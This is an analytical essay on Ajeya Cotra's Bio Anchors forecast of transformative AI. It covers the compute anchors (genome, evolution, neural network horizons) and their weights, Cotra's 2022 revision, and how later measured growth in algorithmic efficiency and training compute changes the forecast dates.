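In 2022, DeepMind published a study of how much data language models should train on, usually called Chinchilla after the model it introduced. Earlier developers had made their models too large for the data they used. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla results suggested about 20. The results also implied that data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, an exponent of 1 rather than 0.8. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a critique of this part of the method, calls this the most careful measurement of the exponent for large-scale language models.

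At 20 samples per parameter, Cotra's model would need 6 × 10¹⁵ samples. That is about nine times as many as in the calculation above, and sixty times the roughly 10¹⁴ implied by her published median for the medium horizon. Chinchilla therefore raises the neural network estimates by one or two orders of magnitude, all else equal. This is a significant correction, but Cotra had used a range of exponents, and the correction is much smaller than the difference between her short and long horizons.

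However, DeepMind also found that a smaller model trained on more data could outperform a larger one that used the same amount of computation. If better training means a model needs fewer parameters to match a brain, the estimate falls. With an exponent of 1, a model a third of the size needs a third of the samples and a third of the computation per sample, so training it takes about a ninth of the computation, which would cancel the ninefold increase. Cotra set the model's size by comparison with the brain, so her formula doesn't include this trade-off.

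The formula also assumes that the same exponent applies to every task. Measured exponents often differ a lot between tasks, but *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* doesn't treat this as a refutation, because the measurements are noisy and even expert teams have got them wrong. It tentatively concludes that forecasters can't, in practice, work out a transformative model's training compute from horizon lengths, because horizon length is too hard to measure and techniques such as training on easy tasks before hard ones can greatly reduce the compute needed. Training a model on text and then adapting it to longer tasks reduces compute in a similar way, which favours Cotra's shorter horizons.

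### The genome anchor

The human genome contains about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes of information. Evolution searched among these small genomes, each of which guides the growth of a large brain, rather than adjusting each of the brain's synapses. The genome anchor assumes that researchers could do something similar, with a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The horizon is between 1 and 32 years, since evolution needed a generation to test each genome.

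The genome anchor's model has 400,000 times fewer parameters than the one in the neural network anchors. Because the number of training samples scales with parameter count to the power of 0.8, it needs about 30,000 times fewer samples. This explains most of the difference between the long-horizon median of 10³⁸ FLOP and the genome anchor's 3 × 10³³.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build such a model. Each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations at a time, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and nobody knew whether the usual training methods would work on it. She found it more plausible that the genome indicates how much a model must learn over long horizons. An ordinary network might learn most of what it needs from short tasks and require only about as many long-horizon samples as the genome has bytes.

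She also tested the idea on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour, as a person can. She guessed that this would take a model between a bee and a mouse in size, running on about 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. By the neural network method, training it would cost about $200 million, so it wasn't surprising that nobody had done it. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so at one sample per byte the genome method gives

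10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

or less than $3 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way without much success, and Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. The test is a good one in principle, because the two methods make different predictions about something affordable. But it depends on her guess about the size of model required, and the failures could have had other causes.

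### The weights

The last of the six anchors is the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons evolved, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave each anchor a weight, meaning the probability that it describes the least computation that would be enough with 2020 algorithms. The table lists the anchors from least to most computation.

| Hypothesis | What sets the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
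|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | Parameters equal to the bytes in the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
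| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | No estimate | None | 10% | 100% |

Epoch AI gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, but the table uses the figures in Cotra's text. Cotra also states that the three hypotheses requiring the least compute add up to 35%.

The weights are mostly judgement. Cotra called them the "most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise in her interview with Filan, and most of the criticism she had received was about them. She based them partly on evidence, giving less weight to the lifetime anchor because models had consistently needed more examples than people, and to the genome anchor because nobody was successfully building models like that. But no experiment shows whether the medium horizon should get 30% or 15%.

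She started from the long horizon, which she considered a cautious default because it assumes no shortcuts. She thought there was an 80% chance that this much computation or less would be enough, but she could see how someone might put the chance at one in three. That person could accept all her calculations and still get a median in the range of the evolution anchor, several orders of magnitude above hers.

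### Combining the anchors

Cotra combined the anchors by taking a weighted average of the probabilities under each one, not of their compute estimates. If she gave a certain amount of computation a 60% chance of being enough under one hypothesis and a 20% chance under another, and weighted the two equally, the combined chance would be 40%. Averaging the compute estimates would be useless because the evolution anchor would dominate the result. Even with a weight of 10%, its estimate of 10⁴¹ would add 10⁴⁰ to the average. Averaging probabilities is a reasonable way to handle hypotheses of which at most one is right. It shows how uncertain the forecaster is, but it doesn't make the hypotheses more accurate.

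Cotra told Filan that the median stayed similar when she gave all the anchors equal weight, and when she used only the three neural network anchors. This stability follows from where the anchors happen to lie, and the median could be just as stable if all of them were wrong. Averaging the exponents in the table gives about 34.5 with Cotra's weights, 34.3 with equal weights, and 34.5 with only the neural network anchors. The hypotheses that require less compute than the medium horizon and those that require more lie at similar distances on either side of it, so they roughly cancel out.

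The weights matter much more for the chance that transformative AI arrives soon. If Cotra had divided her 90% equally among the six anchors, the lifetime anchor would have had 15% instead of 5%. She acknowledged that equal weights gave quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years. Her judgement therefore affected the forecast most in the years that mattered most to Open Philanthropy, which mainly wanted to know whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years.

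The six anchors also aren't independent, since they all depend on how much computation neurons perform. If the true figure for the human brain were 100 times higher than Cotra's, the lifetime and genome estimates would rise 100-fold. The neural network estimates would rise about 4,000-fold, because a larger model also needs more data. An error in that figure would shift every estimate in the same direction, so changing the anchors' weights couldn't correct it.

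Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method, but defended it in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra's aims were also fairly modest. People had tended to expect human-level AI either any day now or in about 70 years, and she thought they should spread their probabilities out more. Her combined estimate does this, spanning about 22 orders of magnitude of compute. Whether it also limits how late transformative AI could arrive depends on how seriously we can take evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP as a maximum.

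## Whether evolution sets an upper limit

Someone who rejects Cotra's other anchors might still accept the evolution anchor, because we know evolution produced human intelligence. If a blind process did this with a certain amount of computation, engineers who know what they are looking for shouldn't need more. The amount depends on how long animals have had brains and how much computation those brains performed at any one time.

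### Counting worms

Virtually all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first neurons to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶. She assumed that the average animal over this period was tiny and computed about as much as a nematode, a kind of small worm. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she put its nervous system at 10,000 FLOP/s. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive at any time, so the total is

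10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The 2026 article in Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor, which is 10,000 times too high. The article also says that the anchor correctly treats all animals except nematodes as a rounding error. This is plausible for most of history but not for the present, because seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes' 10²⁵.

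The total is very uncertain even if the method is right. Carlsmith's estimates for the human brain imply between 0.1 and 100 FLOP/s per synapse. If the same range applies to worms, and we use the lowest and highest estimates of the number of worms, the total could be from about 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

### From a cost to a ceiling

To treat 10⁴¹ FLOP as the most that training could require, we have to accept roughly these premises:

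1. The computation in animal brains is a fair measure of what it took to produce human intelligence.
2. Evolution would usually succeed again with about the same amount of computation.
3. Developers can search for a capable model at least as efficiently as mutation and natural selection did.
4. A model as intelligent as a person would be transformative.

The premise about human-level intelligence is probably the safest, since people could run many copies of a model as good as a scientist. The other premises are all open to dispute.

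Cotra did not treat her evolution anchor as a strict upper limit. Its 10⁴¹ FLOP is the median of a wide distribution, so half of the anchor's probability lies above that figure. Half of the anchor's 10% weight, plus the 10% she reserved for the possibility that every anchor was too low, gives at least a 15% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough with 2020 algorithms. She thought someone could defend reserving 25% for that possibility, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

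She also chose not to lower the estimate, a decision she called an "easy fudge", although she thought developers could easily improve on evolution. She gave two reasons. She might have undercounted, for example by leaving out the precursors of neurons. Lowering the estimate by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon estimate of 10³⁸ FLOP, which would have been odd because the evolution anchor is supposed to describe a world in which training methods work worse than expected.

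### The world around the brains

Cotra's total covers only the neurons, but rerunning evolution would also require simulating the environment they respond to. A worm's neurons, for example, respond to what the worm touches and smells, so the simulation would have to include the soil. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft Ahuja and Schmidt wrote during a 2023 mentorship programme, collects estimates of how much this and other corrections would matter.

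| Correction | Effect on the total | Corrected total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Add one computer running the video game Minecraft | Adds 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10⁴¹ |
| Add a simulation of the atmosphere | Adds at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 10⁴¹ |
| Estimate from the energy the Earth receives | 10,000 times higher | 10⁴⁵ |
| Simulate every atom | 10¹⁹ times higher | 10⁶⁰ |
| Allow for a lucky outcome | Up to a million times higher | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ |
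| Use the energy efficiency of the human body | About a fifth | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

The Minecraft correction is tiny because it assumes a single computer doing 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which could hardly simulate a world for 10²¹ worms. If every five-metre square of the Earth's surface had its own Minecraft computer, the total of about 2 × 10¹³ computers would perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, as much as all the worms. That would double the estimate, a negligible change given how rough it is. But if every worm needed its own Minecraft computer, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, 50 million times Cotra's figure.

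It is unclear how detailed the world would have to be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that could produce intelligent life and made little progress. They considered including only what human senses can detect, but this would leave out microorganisms, which strongly influenced human evolution.

The estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP comes from the blogger Meandering Moose, who argued that evolution works by changing DNA, so a true upper limit has to include molecules. He allowed one FLOP per second for each atom, 10²⁸ atoms per person and 10¹⁰ people, then multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per second per atom is far too low and the factor of a million is arbitrary. The compute needed for a simulation this detailed would be a very safe upper limit, but it would be almost useless for forecasting when AI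 will arrive.

Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, avoided the question of detail by starting from energy. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. By Landauer's principle, that much energy could erase about 10⁴⁵ bits at the Earth's surface temperature. Erdil reduced this to 10³⁶ FLOP a year, because one operation probably takes hundreds of erasures, real systems are much less efficient than the theoretical limit, and most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution. Over a billion years, this adds up to 10⁴⁵ FLOP. That total probably covers all neural activity and much more, but it might not cover simulating the environment, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

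Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Erdil's estimate by assuming that the Earth's energy produced computation no more efficiently than a human body or brain does. They got upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for the body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ for the brain, both slightly below Cotra's figure. However, the method they describe gives a much higher limit. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, and a billion years of the Earth's energy is 4 × 10³³ joules, so the limit would be about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Erdil's allowance for energy unrelated to evolution would lower this by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which still leaves at least 10⁴⁴. Their result is therefore not a good reason to lower the anchor.

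Simulating the environment could add almost nothing to the total or make it millions of times larger. This uncertainty is a serious problem for the claim that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to rerun evolution. It matters less for building AI, because developers may not need to simulate a natural world. Training a language model to predict existing text, for example, requires no simulated world.

### A lucky planet

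Even a perfect count of evolution's computation would cover only one successful attempt, and we don't know how many attempts fail. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rarely this happens elsewhere (an observation selection effect). Suppose intelligence evolves on only one Earth-like planet in a million, and that evolution there took 10⁴¹ FLOP. If the observers on that planet reran evolution, each attempt would have a one-in-a-million chance of success, so they should expect to need about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. They would underestimate this by a factor of a million if they counted only the computation in their own planet's history.

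Erdil estimated the size of this correction using a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's median scenario, a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 10²⁰, after roughly six very unlikely steps. Offsetting those odds would take far less than 10²⁰ times as much computation, because one long run, unlike many short ones, doesn't have to start again after each failure. While success is still unlikely, the chance of completing six hard steps grows roughly with the sixth power of the time available, so a run 2,000 times longer would be about 10²⁰ times as likely to succeed. With only three hard steps, the run would have to be about five million times longer. Erdil concluded that the correction was probably no more than six orders of magnitude.

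It might also be zero. Hanson's model spaces the hard steps about evenly through the Earth's history, which would put the last one around 300 million years ago. Erdil argued that the abilities relevant to general intelligence all developed in the last 10 million years. If so, they developed too quickly to have involved a hard step, and the unlikely events happened earlier, perhaps before anything a developer would need to copy had evolved.

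Other intelligent animals also provide some evidence. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved their intelligence separately from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm, so Shulman considers their level of intelligence relatively easy to evolve from that starting point. But he allows that the step from their intelligence to human intelligence may have been hard. The common ancestor may also have had, by luck, an unusually good brain design that was easy to extend, and similar abilities in its descendants can't rule this out.

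### Worms that were not our ancestors

The worm count may also be too high, because most of the animals in it weren't human ancestors. Nematodes belong to a separate branch of the animal kingdom, and someone trying to evolve human intelligence would have little reason to simulate every other branch in full.

Counting only direct ancestors would instead make the estimate too low. Natural selection depends on some animals failing to reproduce while others succeed, so the count should include the whole population to which our ancestors belonged at each time. Suppose that population always contained a billion animals with mouse-sized brains, each performing 10¹² FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, they would perform 10³⁷ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Cotra's figure. These numbers are only illustrative, but the assumed brain size is generous, since the earliest animals with neurons had far smaller brains than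 mice.

This objection supports using 10⁴¹ FLOP as a ceiling, because a ceiling can safely be too high. The reduction may not be so large, though. Worms, insects and other animals were food, parasites or competitors for our ancestors, so leaving out their brains may just move the computation into the simulation of the environment.

### Searching better than evolution

The best reason to expect that training will take less than 10⁴¹ FLOP is that developers can search more efficiently than evolution did. If a network has a million parameters, testing a small change to each one separately would take a million runs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works out which way to adjust all of them using about as much computation as three runs. Natural selection gets much less information from each animal, because whether it reproduces depends on all its genes at once and partly on luck.

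Cotra gives two other ways to improve on evolution. Developers could design environments that test exactly the abilities they want, and they could choose the population size. In nature, population size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, a number probably far larger than an efficient search would use. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thinks evolutionary methods are so inefficient that the evolution anchor should have a weight of 3% instead of 10%.

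Existing models support this. The animals in Cotra's calculation together performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a rate at which all of AlphaStar's training would have taken a hundredth of a second. She argued that if developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution at the same rate. Epoch AI notes that PaLM's training compute was 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

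The comparison makes language models look more efficient than they are, because they learn from text written by people whom evolution had already produced. This doesn't matter much for an upper limit, since developers have the text and don't need to evolve the people who wrote it. A stronger reservation is that efficient training on current tasks doesn't guarantee efficient training on everything a transformative model must do. If some essential ability can't be learned from text and gives only rare or noisy feedback, gradient descent may lose much of its advantage over evolution.

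Developers also have to know which designs to search through. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Bio Anchors, points out that brains have more complicated connections than the neural networks of 2020, and that their structure changes during an animal's life. Nobody knows how to specify the full range of designs that evolution explored. A project could therefore have 10⁴¹ FLOP and still fail because no design it tried was good enough. Ahuja and Schmidt couldn't quantify this objection.

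So evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP can't serve as a strict upper limit. It would probably be enough to train a transformative model, but mostly because modern training is efficient, which has little to do with the number of worms that have lived. If gradient descent keeps even part of its advantage on the remaining tasks, 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough even if the worm count is off by a few orders of magnitude.

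### Removing the anchor's weight

The evolution anchor has very little effect on Cotra's forecast for the next few decades. At 2020 prices, 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost about ten billion times the world's annual output, so the anchor adds little to the chance of transformative AI before 2050. Epoch AI puts that chance at about 47%. If we remove the anchor and divide its 10% weight among the others in proportion to their weights, the chance rises to at most 0.47 ÷ 0.9, or 52%, and the median moves from 2052 to about 2049.

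Someone persuaded by the objections about the environment or luck should instead move the evolution anchor's 10% weight to the possibility that training takes more computation than any anchor predicts. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. The chance of it arriving by 2050 then falls by at most ten percentage points, and probably by much less, because the anchor contributed so little to it. The chance by 2100 could fall more, from 78% to as low as 68%. It can't fall further, even if evolution took 10⁶⁰ FLOP, because the anchor had only 10% of the weight.

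The evolution anchor matters much more to people who doubt the other anchors. Someone who thinks AI models will learn far less efficiently than Cotra expects might put 60% of their probability on it. Raising its compute estimate by six orders of magnitude could then remove most of their reason to expect transformative AI this century. So besides knowing that evolution succeeded once, they need some evidence about how often it would have failed.

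## From compute to a date, and how the inputs turned out

An estimate of how much compute training takes becomes a forecast only when combined with an estimate of what people can afford. Cotra projected three trends to get from one to the other. Epoch AI summarises her assumptions roughly as follows:

- Algorithms: better methods halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between the anchors.
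- Prices: the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- Spending: after 2025, the most anyone will spend on one training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the annual output of the world's largest economy.

She based the spending limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Her projection starts in 2025 because she expected spending to rise rapidly between 2020 and 2025 and then grow more slowly.

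The table applies these trends to the median medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Its illustrative assumptions are that the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2025, that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 2.5 years, and that the largest economy stays at $20 trillion a year, which caps spending on a training run at $200 billion.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of training | Largest budget |
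|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.9 × 10³³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $1,200 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2040 | 1.2 × 10³² | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $4.6 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10³¹ | 10²⁰ | $290 billion | $200 billion |
| 2050 | 7.3 × 10³⁰ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | $18 billion | $200 billion |

The training becomes affordable in about 2046. Cotra repeated this calculation for her whole range of possible requirements to find how likely the affordable amount of compute was to be enough in each year. The probability was about 8% by 2030, 17% by 2036, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

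These are the chances that a project could afford the training, and they don't account for the time training takes. Cotra thought they were too high for the near future, because regulation or some unforeseen bottleneck could get in the way, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then. The limits also matter more in the later years, since a millionfold fall in price takes about 20 halvings, or 50 years, so computation stops getting cheaper in the 2070s.

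### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra shortened her own forecast two years after she published the report. Stein-Perlman (2022) announced the change that August in a post titled *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and now put it at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that the bar for transformative AI might be lower than she had thought. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. But a model that automated most of the work of AI research might soon lead to one that could do the rest. If people working alone would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, and using AI to do the development made the work ten times faster, it would take one year.

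This also weakened her argument for longer horizons. She had thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which raised her median estimate of the horizon to several subjective hours. She still hadn't seen much evidence that developers could cheaply train a model to learn this way. But a model that speeds up AI research might not need to learn that efficiently, since there is a lot of code to train on and small experiments give quick feedback. So she gave explicit weight to a brain-sized version of GPT-3 with a horizon of about one second.

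Cotra had other reasons too. Research funding would probably grow if AI products made money, which would speed up progress in chips and algorithms. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. By the trends in her report, correcting this brings the date forward by about two and a half years, or about four if spending has already reached its limit, so it can't explain most of a ten-year change.

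Some readers thought the revision went too far, and others thought it didn't go far enough. One objected that human labour isn't the main bottleneck in AI research, because recent record results had come from fairly simple techniques and a huge amount of compute. A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would still have to wait for its computers. This is a good objection to the idea that automating researchers would speed up progress tenfold, though better algorithms would also let the same computers do more.

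Another reader noticed that Cotra's probability of transformative AI rose by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 and then by only 1 point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that spending was rising quickly because it had started low, and that companies would find it hard to keep increasing their budgets if tens of billions of dollars a year hadn't produced transformative AI by the 2040s. A slowdown in spending growth makes sense, but as the reader pointed out, nobody could be confident that it would come around 2040, and uncertainty about its timing should make the yearly increase in probability shrink more gradually.

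Cotra also mentioned some psychological pressures. Changing her forecast a lot would make her earlier view look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to change it too little. But most people around her believed in short timelines, and she had constantly heard that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short.

### Three growth rates

The three trends can be combined into one growth rate for effective compute, which counts a gain from better algorithms as if it were extra compute. If algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the yearly growth is

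2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The medium-horizon estimate is 11 orders of magnitude higher, so at 2.5 times a year it takes

11 ÷ log₁₀(2.5) ≈ 28 years

to get there, which means about 2048. Scott Alexander's February 2026 article in Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute has in fact grown about 10.7 times a year. At that rate, the same distance takes only about 11 years and the date is 2031.

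The calculation leaves out Cotra's limits and the fast early rise in spending. With the $1 billion budget assumed above, the largest run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,300 times as much as GPT-3. Compute would therefore have grown 4.2 times a year, before counting better algorithms. Including this early rise moves the date from 2048 to about 2044, and adding the limit on spending then delays it to 2046.

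Alexander says that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. The early rise could explain why this is higher than 2.5. In the illustration, effective compute grows by a factor of about 5.6 a year until 2025 and 2.5 a year afterwards, which averages 3.7 over the 2020s. Alexander may also have made a mistake, because he gives the same 3.6 for the measured growth in compute without better algorithms. For forecasts that run to 2050, 2.5 is the better summary of what Cotra assumed.

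Alexander took the 10.7 from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. In that data, compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, which multiply to roughly 10.7. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the length of training runs, which also increased. They also estimated algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, while the measured rate was about 200%.

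### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra had warned that, of the four main parts of her model, she knew least about algorithms and had spent the least time on them. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Christiano estimated halving times of 13 to 36 months from an older study by Katja Grace, which covered six other fields.

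She then lengthened these times to between two and three years. Researchers can try out ideas directly on an image-recognition test, but they can't do so on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, so progress on it has to be indirect. Such a model might also need separate improvements in several abilities, such as vision, language and movement.

Both arguments were reasonable, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction. A halving time of 16 months is a gain of 68% a year. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between her estimate and the measured one, and the rest comes from the image-recognition study. Alexander's explanation is that progress looks slower on an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on the hard tasks at the frontier. He reports that the apparent rate can differ tenfold between tasks.

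Some readers noticed the problem early. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 post asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years. The commenter had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, among others, that newer data suggested it was doubling every year. Another reader replied that even the 16-month figure was notably faster than hers, but somewhat agreed with her reasons for caution.

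*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three later estimates for language models. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, which implies halving about every six months. Gundlach and colleagues, also in 2025, estimated growth of about threefold a year, or halving about every 7.5 months, from the prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

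The agreement among the three estimates is a little less impressive than it looks, since one is a guess and another infers efficiency from prices. Epoch AI also had few data points and couldn't fully separate better algorithms from better training data, so an improvement that came from removing junk from the training text will look like an algorithmic advance. This doesn't matter much for forecasting as long as the improvements continue, but there may be less junk left to remove each time.

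Gains that depend on the size of the model are harder to allow for. The transformer, the design behind current language models, beats older designs at today's scale but does worse than them at small scales. Suppose a new design has no advantage in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP but needs only a tenth of the compute to match an older design trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers will find a tenfold gain if they test it on large models and no gain if they test it on small ones. Developers also have to scale up to get the gain. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, algorithms will improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly, and multiplying the two growth rates will give dates that are too early.

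### Which error mattered most

We can test Alexander's diagnosis by changing one growth rate at a time. The table shows when effective compute reaches 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, starting from GPT-3 in 2020. The column for Cotra's growth rates has compute growing by a factor of 4.2 a year until 2025 and 1.9 a year afterwards. The last column uses the measured factor of 3.6 a year throughout. Neither column includes her limits.

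| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain each year | Date with Cotra's compute growth | Date with compute growing 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, halving every 2.5 years | 1.3 times | 2044 | 2036 |
| Hernandez and Brown, every 16 months | 1.7 times | 2039 | 2034 |
| Sevilla, every year | 2 times | 2036 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI, every 8 months | 2.8 times | 2033 | 2031 |
| Amodei, every 6 months | 4 times | 2031 | 2029 |

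Replacing Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with Epoch AI's moves the date from 2044 to 2033. Replacing only her compute growth moves it to 2036. So Alexander is right that algorithmic progress was the larger error and that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast close to current ones. But the error in compute growth matters nearly as much, and it is in her forecast for the years after 2025, when she expected spending to grow more slowly.

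The choice among recent estimates makes much less difference. Shortening the halving time from eight months to six changes the date by about two years. Even a twofold gain each year, well below the recent estimates, gives a date in the 2030s with either rate of compute growth.

The table also shows that an error in a growth rate shifts the date much more than an error in the requirement, because the growth error compounds every year. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a requirement that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by about two and a half years. The error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress shifted it by 11 years, as much as an error of more than four orders of magnitude in the requirement would.

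### Whether compute kept growing

Training compute grew about as fast as Cotra expected in the first few years. GPT-4, released less than three years after GPT-3, took about 70 times as much compute, which is growth of roughly 4.7 times a year. Epoch AI measured growth of 3.6 times a year, slightly below the 4.2 in the illustration. Cotra's forecast was good, given that in 2020 no company had spent close to a billion dollars on a training run.

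What has happened since is less clear. In *AI in 2040*, Epoch AI's researchers describe Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as Grok 3 with more reinforcement learning. They think the added training took less compute than Grok 3 had, so the total would be less than double. One of them took this as a sign that growth might already be slowing. A single model from one company is weak evidence, but Cotra's model predicted this kind of slowdown for this period.

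They also don't expect training runs to get any longer. Suppose better chips and algorithms make training four times faster each year. A run that would take 24 months if it started today would take six months if it started a year from now, so it would finish six months earlier. A developer planning a very long run therefore does better to wait. Longer runs contributed to the measured 3.6, so compute will grow more slowly without them unless spending or chips make up the difference.

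Crox allowed for such a slowdown. He assumed that growth in compute would fall from a factor of 4 a year to about 2.5 by 2030, because continuing at the old rate would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

In Crox's calculation, the faster growth rates moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034, although Alexander writes that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. The rest of the shift came from lowering the model's compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox lowered it because he judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which under the model's assumptions meant that full automation was nearer than Davidson had thought. He called this the more debatable of the two changes, and found the 2.5% hard to establish from data.

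About half the shift to 2030 depends on a judgement about how useful AI already was in 2024, which nobody could have made in 2020. So Davidson's model would not have predicted 2030 even with perfect knowledge of growth rates.

### Critics who questioned the inputs

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was mostly a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, which has made computation steadily cheaper. If the price keeps falling for long enough, even an enormous amount of computation becomes affordable, so the details of the anchors hardly matter.

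Alexander never fully understood the objection, because every forecast has background assumptions and this one was still useful given that assumption. But the published model did depend heavily on hardware getting cheaper, as nostalgebraist claimed. If the price of computation had stayed at its 2020 level and everything else in the first illustration had gone as Cotra assumed, the medium-horizon training would have become affordable in about 2071 instead of 2046.

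If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same freeze in prices moves the date only from 2032 to 2035. Moore's law mattered so much in Cotra's model partly because she assumed such slow algorithmic progress. Nostalgebraist's more important criticism turned out to be one made almost as an aside, that the algorithm forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

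Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* two years after Cotra's report, with more data than she had. He correctly expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had. He also objected that she had used single fixed values for the halving time of prices and the rate of algorithmic progress, instead of ranges that could change over time. He argued that this made the model too confident, even though it spread its probability over many orders of magnitude of compute.

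With the halving time fixed at 2.5 years, the central requirement becomes affordable in 2044. The previous table also gives dates of 2039 for a halving time of 16 months, 2033 for eight months and 2031 for six months. Someone who thought all four halving times equally likely would have given at least a one-in-four chance that the requirement becomes affordable by 2031. Nobody in 2020 had evidence for weighting them equally, but Cotra had a measured rate of 16 months and said that some readers would want to shorten it, so a range that included faster progress would have fitted her own description of the evidence.

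Alexander thinks a formal test of how the result changes with each input would have exposed the problem. Cotra had said which inputs mattered most and given readers a way to change them, but she still put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as 2030.

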